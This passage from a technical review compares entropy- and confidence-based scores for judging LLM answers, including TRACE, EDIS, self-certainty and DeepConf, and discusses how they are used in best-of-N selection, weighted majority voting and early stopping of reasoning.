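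H = H(s) + s × H(connectives) + (1 − s) × H(content)

where H(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next.

At the start of a sentence, all three choices are open. Suppose a connective has a probability of 0.5, four connectives are equally likely, and the content is almost settled, with an entropy of 0.08 nats. The token entropy is then 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.04, or 1.43 nats. Now suppose that in the middle of a calculation, a connective has a probability of only 0.02, only one connective is possible, and the content has an entropy of 1.34 nats. The token entropy is then 0.10 + 0 + 1.31, or 1.41 nats. Token entropy is slightly higher at the first position, although content entropy is more than sixteen times as high at the second.

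Papamichalis and Ruane examined what drives entropy at the 20% of positions where it is highest. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, connectives and formatting drove the entropy at 41% of these positions, compared with at most 3% in the older models GPT-2 and Pythia. Even in the reasoning model, content accounted for about 60% of the average entropy. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters.

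Discarding the connectives would lose information, since "but" and "so" lead to different continuations. In the same reasoning model, knowing which connective the model wrote reduced the uncertainty about the next piece of content by 0.81 nats. Wang and colleagues tested whether high-entropy positions matter by changing the temperature only there. Lowering it at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it everywhere else, so some of this uncertainty evidently helps the model find the right answer.

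Other high-entropy positions make no difference to the reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model whose probability is split between "company" and "company's". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most words used to plan the next move have high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Even "wait" has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes its use in rethinking, before the probability of the answer jumps, from its use in checking the work afterwards.

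A high mean entropy can come from confused or careful reasoning. The same problem limits scores that use only the highest-entropy tokens. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict whether its code was correct. Classifiers that used only the high-entropy tokens did no better than a classifier that used a single token near the end.

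### TRACE

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine three numbers, so that the score doesn't depend entirely on any one way of summarising the trace:

R = 0.40 × D + 0.40 × M + 0.20 × L

D is an average of the token entropies that gives more weight to early tokens. M is the entropy of the four-token window where entropy is highest, so low-entropy tokens elsewhere in the answer can't hide a short uncertain stretch. L is the summed surprisal of the chosen tokens divided by T^¼, where T is the number of tokens, which makes it a compromise between the sum and the mean. If an answer doubles in length with the same surprisal per token, the sum doubles, the mean stays the same and L grows by a factor of 1.68.

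The confidence score is e^−R. It needs no labels or extra generation, and its weights are the same for every task and model. The score isn't a probability of being right, but a second version, TRACE+, estimates that probability with a logistic regression fitted to answers whose correctness is known. The regression's inputs include the entropy of the first three tokens, the mean entropy, the slope, the logarithm of the answer's length, and averages of entropy and surprisal that give more weight to early tokens.

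Xu and colleagues compared both versions with 19 other scores on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks were questions about passages in several languages (MLQA), arithmetic word problems (SVAMP), trivia (TriviaQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the AUROC for the most relevant scores.

| Score | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
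| Sequence surprisal | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| Surprisal per token | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.719 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.697 | 0.816 | 0.796 | 0.626 | 0.734 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.820 | 0.613 | 0.735 |
| Worst window | 0.753 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.625 | 0.754 |
| First tokens | 0.688 | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.629 | 0.734 |
| Last tokens | 0.600 | 0.801 | 0.722 | 0.553 | 0.669 |
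| Variance | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.775 | 0.624 | 0.705 |
| Slope | 0.445 | 0.351 | 0.235 | 0.435 | 0.366 |
| TRACE | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.641 | 0.772 |
| TRACE+ (fitted on labels) | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.792 |

Plain sequence surprisal had the highest average AUROC of the 19 scores, at 0.758, compared with 0.754 for the worst window and 0.734 for mean token entropy. TRACE improved on surprisal by only 0.014. TRACE+ had a larger lead, but that comparison isn't like-for-like because the AUROC of the other scores involved no fitting.

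### Why plain surprisal does so well

Most of sequence surprisal's advantage comes from one task, MLQA. Without it, surprisal's average AUROC is 0.740, compared with 0.746 for mean token entropy, 0.755 for the worst window and 0.767 for TRACE. On MLQA, dividing surprisal by length reduces its AUROC from 0.812 to 0.694, which suggests that answer length was a strong clue to whether an answer was wrong.

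TRACE+ also depends on length. Removing length as an input reduced its average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.757, about the level of plain surprisal, whereas removing the slope made no difference. The 19 baselines include the sum of surprisals but not the sum of entropies, so the comparison can't show whether surprisal is a better signal than entropy or whether a sum is better than a mean on these tasks. A repeat of the test should include the summed path entropy and the number of tokens as separate baselines.

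Spikes also appear to matter. Xu and colleagues sorted answers by their average risk and then by how far the worst part of the trace exceeded that average. Among answers with low average risk, 22% of those with small spikes were wrong, against 55% of those with large ones. The large-spike group also had a somewhat higher average risk (0.090 against 0.064), so spikes don't explain the whole difference. Rearranging the values within the trace reduced TRACE's AUROC from 0.772 to 0.755, so the position of the uncertainty carries some information too.

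The gains from TRACE may not extend to long answers. In the longest third of answers, TRACE and TRACE+ both had an AUROC of 0.741, while the worst window had 0.740. The paper states that TRACE+ ranked best in every length group, but its own figures show an AUROC of 0.752 in the longest group for MARS, which weights tokens by their contribution to the meaning.

The fitted probabilities also transfer poorly. When Xu and colleagues fitted TRACE+ on three tasks and tested it on the fourth, its AUROC stayed close to that of the best baseline. But its Brier score on MLQA was 0.347, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Users who want probabilities on a new task, and not just a ranking, therefore need labelled examples from that task.

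All these figures pool one answer per question, so they don't show whether TRACE can choose between two answers to the same question.

### The direction can change

The slope has an average AUROC of 0.366, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Reversing the score would give 0.634 on average and 0.765 on TriviaQA. On these tasks, falling entropy tended to accompany wrong answers, although Xu and colleagues treated it as a sign of correct ones. A likely reason is that the first token of a short factual answer carries most of the uncertainty. When a model guesses a name, its entropy starts high and drops once it has generated the first part of the name.

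The pattern seems to reverse in long reasoning. *ERR+* (2026) compared right and wrong responses to competition mathematics problems and found that average entropy fell more sharply in the right ones. The relation between mean entropy and correctness can also reverse. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) studied models that reason about images and found that correct answers had higher entropy than incorrect ones throughout.

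Changing the software around the model can reverse the relationship between entropy and correctness. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran the same model, Gemma-4-31B, on the same questions with several agent harnesses, the programs that let a model call tools. With one harness, and with no harness, a group of long wrong attempts had low mean entropy. With another harness, wrong attempts had higher entropy than right ones. Checking whether a higher score indicates a right or wrong answer therefore requires labelled examples from the actual system, even if computing the score does not.

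### Counting spikes

Some scores count sudden changes in the trace. For Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, a burst is a position where entropy rises by more than a threshold over the next few tokens. A rebound is a position where entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than another threshold. Their score is

EDIS = ½ (bursts + rebounds) × (1 + variance)

and a lower value indicates a more stable trace. On 26,356 mathematics answers from a model of 1.5 billion parameters, EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, against 0.673 for mean token entropy.

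This large gap probably has less to do with the dynamics of reasoning than it seems, because the rebound count roughly equals the number of high-entropy tokens. About half of all tokens in a reasoning trace have almost no entropy, so the lowest earlier value soon gets close to zero. After that, nearly every token above the threshold counts as a rebound, whether or not entropy has just fallen.

Neither count is divided by length, so a long answer tends to score worse than a short one with the same density of spikes. Comparing these counts with mean entropy therefore partly compares a total with an average. Answer length and summed path entropy would have been more informative baselines, but the paper includes neither. It also says that the thresholds need adjusting for each new model, which requires at least some labelled examples.

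The shape of the entropy trace can still add useful information to the mean. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) estimates how hard a task is without sampling any answers to it. Its predictions improved when it added the spread of the entropies, their slope, and the averages of the first and last tenth of the trace to the mean.

### The Entropy Area Score

Another way to avoid the problem of connecting words is to check at each point what answer the model would give if it had to stop. After every reasoning token, until the model gives its actual answer, Zhu and colleagues insert the LaTeX command that opens a boxed final answer and measure the entropy after it. Their Entropy Area Score is the sum of these entropies.

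For a multiple-choice question, the next token is a letter, so the entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across A, B, C and D. A choice between "wait" and "but" no longer affects it directly. The measure is still token entropy, but for a token the model did not write at that point. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as a single forward pass, but each position has its own inserted text, so a reasoning trace of 6,000 tokens needs about 6,000 short extra computations.

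Zhu and colleagues tested the score against answer entropy, which measures how much a model's final answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. They used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 64 runs per question in the main experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The correlation there was 0.60 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.54 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On AIME problems it was 0.82 and 0.68, respectively. On GPQA-Diamond, the summed score correlated more strongly with answer entropy than its mean, surprisal per token or response length did.

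A correlation of 0.60 means that the score accounts for about 36% of the variation in answer entropy between questions. Some of this correlation may come from the number of tokens, since a model usually reasons for longer when it is unsure and each extra token adds to the sum. Zhu and colleagues compared the score with length but didn't report how much of the variation the score explains beyond length.

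The score isn't fully label-free, because when the reference answer is longer than one token, the software also inserts all of it except the last token. If the right answer is 204 and the model writes each digit as a separate token, the inserted text already contains 20, so the entropy only measures uncertainty about the final digit. This makes no difference for GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are single letters, but in general the score can't be computed for a question whose answer is unknown. One could insert the start of the model's own final answer instead, but the published correlations might not apply to that version.

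The score does not measure correctness either. The 14-billion-parameter model gave no correct answers to four of the 60 science questions on which its answers varied least. Zhu and colleagues also say the method is unsuitable for code and free text, where many different outputs can be right.

### Does the entropy fall at every step?

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, also tracks uncertainty about the final answer, but measures it by sampling. The model writes one solution, which the software divides into steps. From the end of each step, the model completes the solution five times at temperature 0.7. The entropy of the five final answers is one point on the trajectory. If four completions give 12 and one gives 15, the entropy is 0.50 nats, and if all five agree, it is zero. This entropy is over answers, not next tokens, so an ordinary entropy trace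 isn't enough to compute it.

Zhao calls a solution monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 221 solutions were monotone. Of these, 68.8% were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. Zhao then ran the test on the full GSM8K test set and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

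| Rises in entropy | Correct on GSM8K (1,319 problems) | Correct on MATH-500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None (monotone) | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| One | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| Two | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| Three or more | 63.9% | 9.7% |

In the pilot, the total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had a rank correlation of −0.06 with correctness, which is indistinguishable from zero. Zhao concludes that the shape of the trajectory matters more than the size of the drop.

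A simpler explanation for the null result is that a small drop in entropy can mean an easy question, while a large one can mean a confident error. On an easy question, all five completions may agree from the start, so the entropy begins at zero and can't drop. On a hard question, it may start high and end at zero because all five completions agree on a wrong answer. Correct solutions did have a slightly smaller average drop than incorrect ones, 0.59 nats against 0.68.

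The monotone group also includes easy questions, because a trajectory that stays at zero counts as monotone. Zhao tried to control for difficulty using the agreement between three separately sampled solutions, and monotone solutions still had 2.4 times the odds of being correct. But three samples give only a rough measure of difficulty, so some of its effect may remain. Length also matters, because entropy has more chances to rise in a solution with more steps. In the pilot, preferring shorter solutions did about as well as monotonicity when averaged over all levels of abstention, although monotonicity was better at the level Zhao chose.

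Monotone solutions can still be wrong. In the pilot, 69 of the 221 monotone solutions (31%) were wrong, but this rate depends heavily on the set-up. It was only 6.8% on the full GSM8K set and 36% on MATH-500. The same model solved 63% of the pilot problems but about 90% of the full GSM8K set, a difference that the paper doesn't explain. Three more runs of 300 GSM8K problems with other random seeds gave smaller accuracy gaps between monotone and other solutions, from 5 to 14 percentage points instead of the pilot's 22.

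One robustness check varied the tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats and the pilot result did not change, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Five answers can produce only seven different entropies, and the closest two are 0.105 nats apart. If all five completions give an answer, no tolerance up to 0.10 can change which solutions count as monotone.

The method also takes more computation than a token-entropy score. It needs about 25 partial completions per problem, which Zhao estimates at roughly 1,500 tokens in total, while sampling three complete solutions took 831 tokens. When Zhao kept 73.7% of the problems with each method, ranking by agreement among those three solutions gave 70.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for monotonicity.

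### When a model becomes surer of the wrong answer

Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that lower answer entropy doesn't by itself imply a higher probability of the right answer. For example, if a model goes from giving the right answer and a wrong one a probability of 0.5 each to giving them 0.05 and 0.95, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats, but the right answer becomes a tenth as probable. Scores of this kind therefore also need to assume that steps which reduce the entropy make the right answer more probable on average.

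Whether this holds depends on training. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four sets of reasoning problems. In base models, the probability of the right answer didn't reliably rise when entropy fell. The link was generally stronger after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and in a controlled experiment it emerged during supervised training. It could weaken again on problems that were too hard for the model, where a warning would be most useful.

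## Choosing among candidates and stopping weak ones early

If a model answers the same question many times, some of its answers may be right even when most are wrong. A score that picked out the right ones would raise accuracy without further training. It could also be used to stop weak candidates early, which would save computation. So far, such scores have worked better combined with majority voting than in place of it.

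### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection samples N candidates for one prompt, at a temperature above zero so that they differ. It scores each candidate using the next-token distributions the model computed while generating it, and returns the one with the best score. If the score is mean token entropy, lower is better, so a candidate with 0.21 nats per token is chosen over one with 0.25. Scoring takes little computation, but generating N candidates takes roughly N times as much as generating one.

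Picking a candidate at random gives the accuracy of a single answer, so a useful score has to do better than that. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions with at least one right candidate. Scores are usually compared with majority voting, also called self-consistency, which ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. Majority voting needs no probabilities, but it only works if software can detect when two answers are the same.

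### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score based on how far each predicted distribution is from uniform. For one token, with a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V pⱼ)

This is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the distribution becomes more peaked. A candidate's score is the average of this value over its tokens.

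Entropy also measures distance from uniform, because log V − H is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as self-certainty with the two distributions swapped. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by its probability, so tokens the model would almost never write hardly count, but self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so those improbable tokens account for nearly all of its value.

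The two measures can therefore disagree, as in these two distributions for the Bank of Canada sentence.

| *raise* | *cut* | *hold* | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The first distribution is more certain by entropy because one word is clearly more likely than the others, but the second is more certain by self-certainty because it gives *hold* almost no probability, even though *raise* and *cut* are almost equally likely.

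In some models, the second kind of certainty is the better guide to correctness, though it isn't obvious why. Zhou and colleagues tested a version that uses only the 20 most probable tokens. Its average AUROC for separating right from wrong responses to the same question was 0.615, compared with 0.532 for entropy. Most of the difference came from three of the five models. For Qwen3-8B the values were 0.672 and 0.499, while for Gemma 4-E4B entropy did slightly better.

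Length may be part of the explanation. Kang and colleagues found that the other measures they tried, including entropy, gave higher confidence to longer responses, while self-certainty was largely unrelated to length. Surprisal per token also favoured responses that never reached an answer. Often the model had started repeating itself in these responses, and repetitive text gets a high confidence score because it is easy to predict.

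### Tests against voting and reward models

In tests by Kang and colleagues, selecting answers by self-certainty was more accurate than picking at random but less accurate than majority voting. They sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 49.1% when taking the first usable answer, 56.7% with self-certainty and 63.4% with majority voting. On the easier GSM8K problems, the figures were 82.1%, 88.9% and 91.0%.

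Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, compared selection methods on newer reasoning models, with five candidates per question. The comparison included reward models, separate networks trained to rate answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the reward model it covers has 70 billion parameters.

| Model and test | Random | Self-certainty | Reward model | Majority voting | Upper limit |
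|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.7 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
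| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 92.7 |

On average, self-certainty gained 0.6 points over random choice, the reward model 3.5 and majority voting 5.4. In two rows the self-certainty and random results are identical, including their error margins, which may be a reporting mistake. Without those rows, self-certainty still gained less than a point on average.

Voting probably does so well because it uses all the candidates. Wrong answers often differ while right ones agree, so the right answer tends to get the most votes. In best-of-N selection, a single candidate with a misleadingly high score decides the result, and a larger N makes such a candidate more likely.

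### A vote among five candidates

Voting and scoring can be combined by giving more confident candidates heavier votes. Suppose five candidates have these answers and confidence scores.

| Candidate | Final answer | Confidence | Weight by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| E | 15 | 14 | 4 |

In a plain vote, the answer 12 wins by three votes to two. If each vote counts in proportion to its confidence, 15 wins by 29 to 27. Weighting corrects an error if the right answer is 15, but introduces one if it is 12.

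Real confidence scores are often much closer together. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a correct solution has a self-certainty of 17.81 and a wrong one 17.13. If A, B and C each had 17.1 and D and E each had 17.8, the answer 12 would win by 51.3 to 35.6, and the weights would make almost no difference.

Kang and colleagues avoid this dependence on scale by using ranks. The candidate ranked r out of N gets a vote of

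(N − r + 1)^p

Setting p = 0 gives a plain majority vote, and a very large p gives best-of-N selection. With p = 1, the weights are those in the last column, and the answer 15 wins by nine to six however far apart the scores are. In this example, 12 wins at p = 0.3 and 15 wins at p = 0.5.

On MATH with 64 candidates, the best rank-weighted vote reached 64.1% accuracy, against 63.4% for the plain vote. Averaged over four tests and two sample sizes, accuracy rose from 56.15% to 56.51%. These small gains are slightly optimistic, because the best p depended on the number of candidates and finding it required known answers. Choosing the answer with the highest average confidence was much worse, at 32.9% on MATH, presumably because one confident candidate is then enough for a rare answer to win.

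A score that ranks candidates perfectly can still lead a weighted vote to the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of four wrong candidates that agree, each with a score of 1, and one right candidate with a score of 2. The wrong answer wins by four to two. The accuracy of a weighted vote is therefore a poor test of the score.

### DeepConf

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, made the score local and used it to discard candidates as well as to weight them. Their method, DeepConf, starts from the k most probable tokens at each step:

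token confidence = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

A high average surprisal here means confidence. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the two improbable ones raise the average to 3.08. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it is 1.10. Apart from a constant, this average is self-certainty computed over k tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

DeepConf then averages token confidence over a sliding group, typically of 2,048 tokens. A candidate's lowest-group confidence is the average for its least confident group, much like the worst-window score. A milder version averages the least confident tenth of the groups. Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model settles on its answer. These windows are wide enough that a single "wait" or "however" barely changes the average, though a cluster of them lowers it noticeably.

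Once the candidates are complete, DeepConf keeps the most confident 10% or 90% and weights their votes by confidence. With 512 candidates, keeping 10% leaves about 51. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates per problem and averaged the results over 64 random draws of 512. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, in per cent, on four mathematics competitions, with tail confidence as the confidence measure.

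| Competition | Majority voting | Weighted, no filter | Weighted, top 90% | Weighted, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The paper's headline result is 99.9% on AIME 2025, but on HMMT 2025 the same filter lowered the same model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gain is worth slightly less than one problem and the loss slightly more than one. Repeating the draw 64 times shows that the results are stable on these problems, but not that they would carry over to others.

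Across 23 combinations of model and test, majority voting averaged 83.0% and weighting the votes by tail confidence averaged 83.2%. Keeping only the top 10% of candidates before weighting raised the average to 84.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing candidates.

Fu and colleagues also report results for filtering by lowest-group confidence in 20 settings (five models on four competitions). Keeping the top 10% raised accuracy by 1.22 points on average, with gains of up to 9.38 points in 12 settings and losses of up to 4.69 in the other eight. Keeping the top 90% raised accuracy by 0.17 points on average, with changes ranging from −0.21 to +0.73.

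One model accounts for most of the larger average. DeepSeek-8B, a Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, gained an average of 5.27 points across the four competitions. That leaves an average gain of only about 0.2 points for the other four models.

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare problems on which the model is "confidently wrong" and the most confident candidates share a wrong answer. Filtering is especially risky on these problems because it removes the less confident candidates that might have outvoted the wrong answer.

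### Stopping candidates during generation

Lowest-group confidence never rises as a candidate gets longer, so software can reject a candidate as soon as one group's confidence is too low. The online version of DeepConf first generates 16 complete candidates for each question and sets a threshold s that the most confident 10% or 90% of them would pass. It then stops any new candidate whose current group confidence falls below s and leaves it out of the vote.

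With the 10% setting, s depends on only the one or two most confident of the 16 candidates, so it is a noisy estimate. The noise seems to matter little, since using 8 or 32 candidates in the warm-up usually changed accuracy by less than a point.

A consensus rule determines when the software stops generating candidates. After each one, the software divides the weight of the leading answer by the total weight of all answers. It stops when this share reaches 0.95 or the number of candidates reaches a limit, here 512.

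On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, the 10% version used 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 complete candidates and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote. The 99.9% comes from the offline version with tail confidence, which saves no tokens. Across the three models and four competitions in the main comparison, the 10% version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting. The 90% version used 19% to 59% fewer, and its accuracy stayed within about a point of majority voting's, except in one case where it was 1.6 points higher.

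Much of this saving comes from the consensus rule rather than from stopping weak candidates. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, majority voting used 200 million tokens. Cutting off weak candidates reduced this to 140 million, and adding the consensus rule reduced it to 66 million. With the 90% setting, cutting off candidates saved only about 3%, and the consensus rule produced nearly all of the saving.

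Plain majority voting can also stop sampling early when the answers agree. Komiyama and colleagues do this with a Bayesian test of whether the leading answer would still lead after unlimited sampling. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, stopping after an average of three candidates gave the same accuracy as always sampling ten, and stopping after an average of about ten gave the same accuracy as always sampling a hundred. Majority voting with a rule like this would be a fairer baseline for DeepConf than majority voting over a fixed 512 candidates.

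### What the first thousand tokens reveal

Two studies suggest that weak candidates are hard to recognise from their openings. When Zhou and colleagues averaged their logit-distance measure over the first 1,000 tokens, its AUROC for separating right from wrong responses to the same question was 0.500, no better than guessing. Over the last 1,000 tokens, it was 0.626. When Fu and colleagues kept the 10% of candidates with the most confident openings, average accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.9%.

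The opening of a response does indicate how hard the question is. When two questions had different success rates, the score for the first 1,000 tokens ranked the easier one higher 72.3% of the time, almost as often as the score for the whole response. Early confidence is therefore better suited to deciding how many candidates to generate than which ones to abandon.

Zhou and colleagues built a method on this division. They generate candidates until 32 have a confident enough opening or they reach 256 in total. The final vote includes all of them, weighted by their rank over the last 500 tokens. The method averaged 79.5% accuracy and used 82.4% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 256 candidates, which averaged 78.7%. The baseline again uses a fixed number of candidates, and the median question needed only 32. Zhou and colleagues also set different confidence thresholds for each model, using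 a separate competition.

With all 256 candidates, the weighted vote reached 79.7%, one percentage point above the plain vote. Accuracy improved for four of the five models and was essentially unchanged for the fifth, GPT-OSS-20B, which is consistent with that model's same-question AUROC of only 0.529.

### Other models and tasks

Other groups have used DeepConf as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. The most favourable comparison is in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a vote based on how confidence changes during a response. On average, the new vote beat majority voting by 5.4 points and DeepConf's tail version by 1.7, so the tail version was about 3.7 points ahead of majority voting. The version that averages confidence over the whole response was only 0.6 points ahead. But in *From the Inside Out* (2026), DeepConf scored below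 majority voting in several settings.

On web-browsing tasks, DeepConf improved only slightly on majority voting. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best of several DeepConf variants, with ten candidates, and 43.2% for majority voting. Picking the best variant after seeing the results could account for the difference.

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. With eight candidates on GSM8K, DeepConf solved 33.4% of the problems, self-certainty solved 32.2%, and plain voting at a temperature of 1 solved 31.6%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised plain voting to 41.3%, a far larger gain than either confidence score provided. It is therefore worth checking the sampling settings before adding a confidence score.

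Training also affects how much filtering or weighting candidates can improve a vote. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) filtered candidates by their average log-probability before a 160-candidate vote. This added about 0.5 points for a base model and for two of the three versions trained with reinforcement learning, but only 0.01 points for the most heavily trained version. The paper attributes the smaller gain to training having left little disagreement among the candidates. When nearly all candidates give the same answer, weighting them differently is unlikely to change the winner. Current frontier models have probably had much more reinforcement learning than these, so weighting may help them even less.

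### Ending the reasoning early

Software can also use entropy to determine when to interrupt a single chain of reasoning and prompt the model for its answer. In DeepConf, by contrast, a stopped candidate gives no answer.

One reason to stop a chain early is that the model seems stuck. Guan and colleagues judge this by their ratio of mean entropy over the last 512 tokens to mean entropy over the chain so far. They stop the reasoning when the ratio exceeds 2, so a chain that has averaged 0.3 nats is stopped when its last 512 tokens average more than 0.6. The software checks the ratio only at symbols that mark the end of a unit of reasoning. To stop the reasoning, it inserts the marker that ends it, and the model then writes its answer.

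This raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 points on eight models, but saved few tokens. For a distilled 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.5% while average length fell by only 8%. Each run had a token limit, so some of the gain may come from chains that would otherwise have run out of tokens before answering. A threshold on recent entropy alone reached 74.0%, so the ratio itself contributes less than the overall gain suggests. Guan and colleagues also compared settings on the same tests used for the main results, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

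Early exit can also do harm. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 32.3% to 24.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

Another reason to stop early is that the model seems to have finished reasoning. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) inserts the end-of-reasoning marker at various points, measures the entropy of the next token, and ends the reasoning once this value stabilizes. The paper reports that entropy inside the reasoning is much noisier and has no clear relation to accuracy, as one would expect if connecting words produce many of the peaks.

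With a fixed threshold, a brief dip in entropy can trigger an exit before the answer has settled. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats early exit as change-point detection, which looks for a lasting shift in a signal. Its signal averages over intermediate answers. The method has a proven limit on false alarms, meaning exits before the entropy has settled, but this guarantee doesn't cover cases where the entropy settles but the answer is wrong.

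### When to use a plain majority vote

A plain vote is the better choice if software can compare the final answers, there are enough candidates for a clear winner, and nobody has checked the confidence score on labelled examples from the same model and task. In that case, adding the score would gain about a point on average, but could lose several if the model gives wrong answers high confidence. A vote is also the only one of the two methods that works if a service returns text without token probabilities.

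Someone without labelled examples to check confidence against could keep the top 90% of candidates by confidence, which rarely changed accuracy much. Keeping only the top 10% needs to be checked on labelled examples first, because it produced both the largest gains and the largest losses.

Voting can't recover a right answer that the model consistently gives less often than a wrong one. Komiyama and colleagues sampled GPT-OSS-20B 85 times on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and the most frequent answer was right on 27 of them. On one of the other three, the model never gave the right answer, so no selection method could have helped. On the other two, it gave the right answer 3 and 14 times, so selecting by a good enough score could in principle have found it.

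When two candidates disagree, a vote is tied, and even a weak score is better than choosing at random. A score is also useful for programs and other long outputs, where candidates are rarely identical. Kang and colleagues found that choosing programs by self-certainty beat greedy decoding on both models they tried, and that results improved with more candidates.

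## Path entropy in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model can fill the masked positions of an answer in many orders, and some orders lead to much better answers than others. *Guiding Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Entropy* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a path entropy for these models and used it to select and steer outputs. On LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five tests by about two points, though the choice of order can make a far larger difference.

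### Why the order matters

A decoder that fills one position at a time can generate a 256-token answer in 256! different orders. If the model's predictions were perfect, the probability of a given text would be the same in every order, because the chain rule holds for any order. But real models predict some positions well only after others are filled. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) tests this on long additions with a chain of 28 carries, where the digit at the head of the chain depends on all the digits to its right. When the decoder filled the most confident positions first, the base version of LLaDA got 8.5% of 200 such sums wrong, and some of the wrong digits had very high confidence. The same model got all 200 right when the decoder started from the rightmost digit.

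Filling several positions at once causes a different error, because the model predicts each position separately. Suppose a text has three blanks: a number from 1 to 4, the word *odd* or *even*, and the word *low* (for 1 and 2) or *high* (for 3 and 4). All four numbers are equally likely. A decoder that fills all three blanks at once picks one of 16 equally likely combinations, and 12 of them are contradictory, such as *3, even, low*.

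Having many paths also makes sequence surprisal harder to compute. In a diffusion model, unlike a left-to-right model, the sum of the token surprisals can depend on the path, and the probability of the text combines the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that researchers often report bounds instead of exact likelihoods for these models, and calls uncertainty about whole outputs an open evaluation problem.

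### State entropy and path entropy

The state entropy of a partly filled text is the mean token entropy over its masked positions:

h(x) = (1/|M|) Σ Hᵢ(x), summed over the positions i in M

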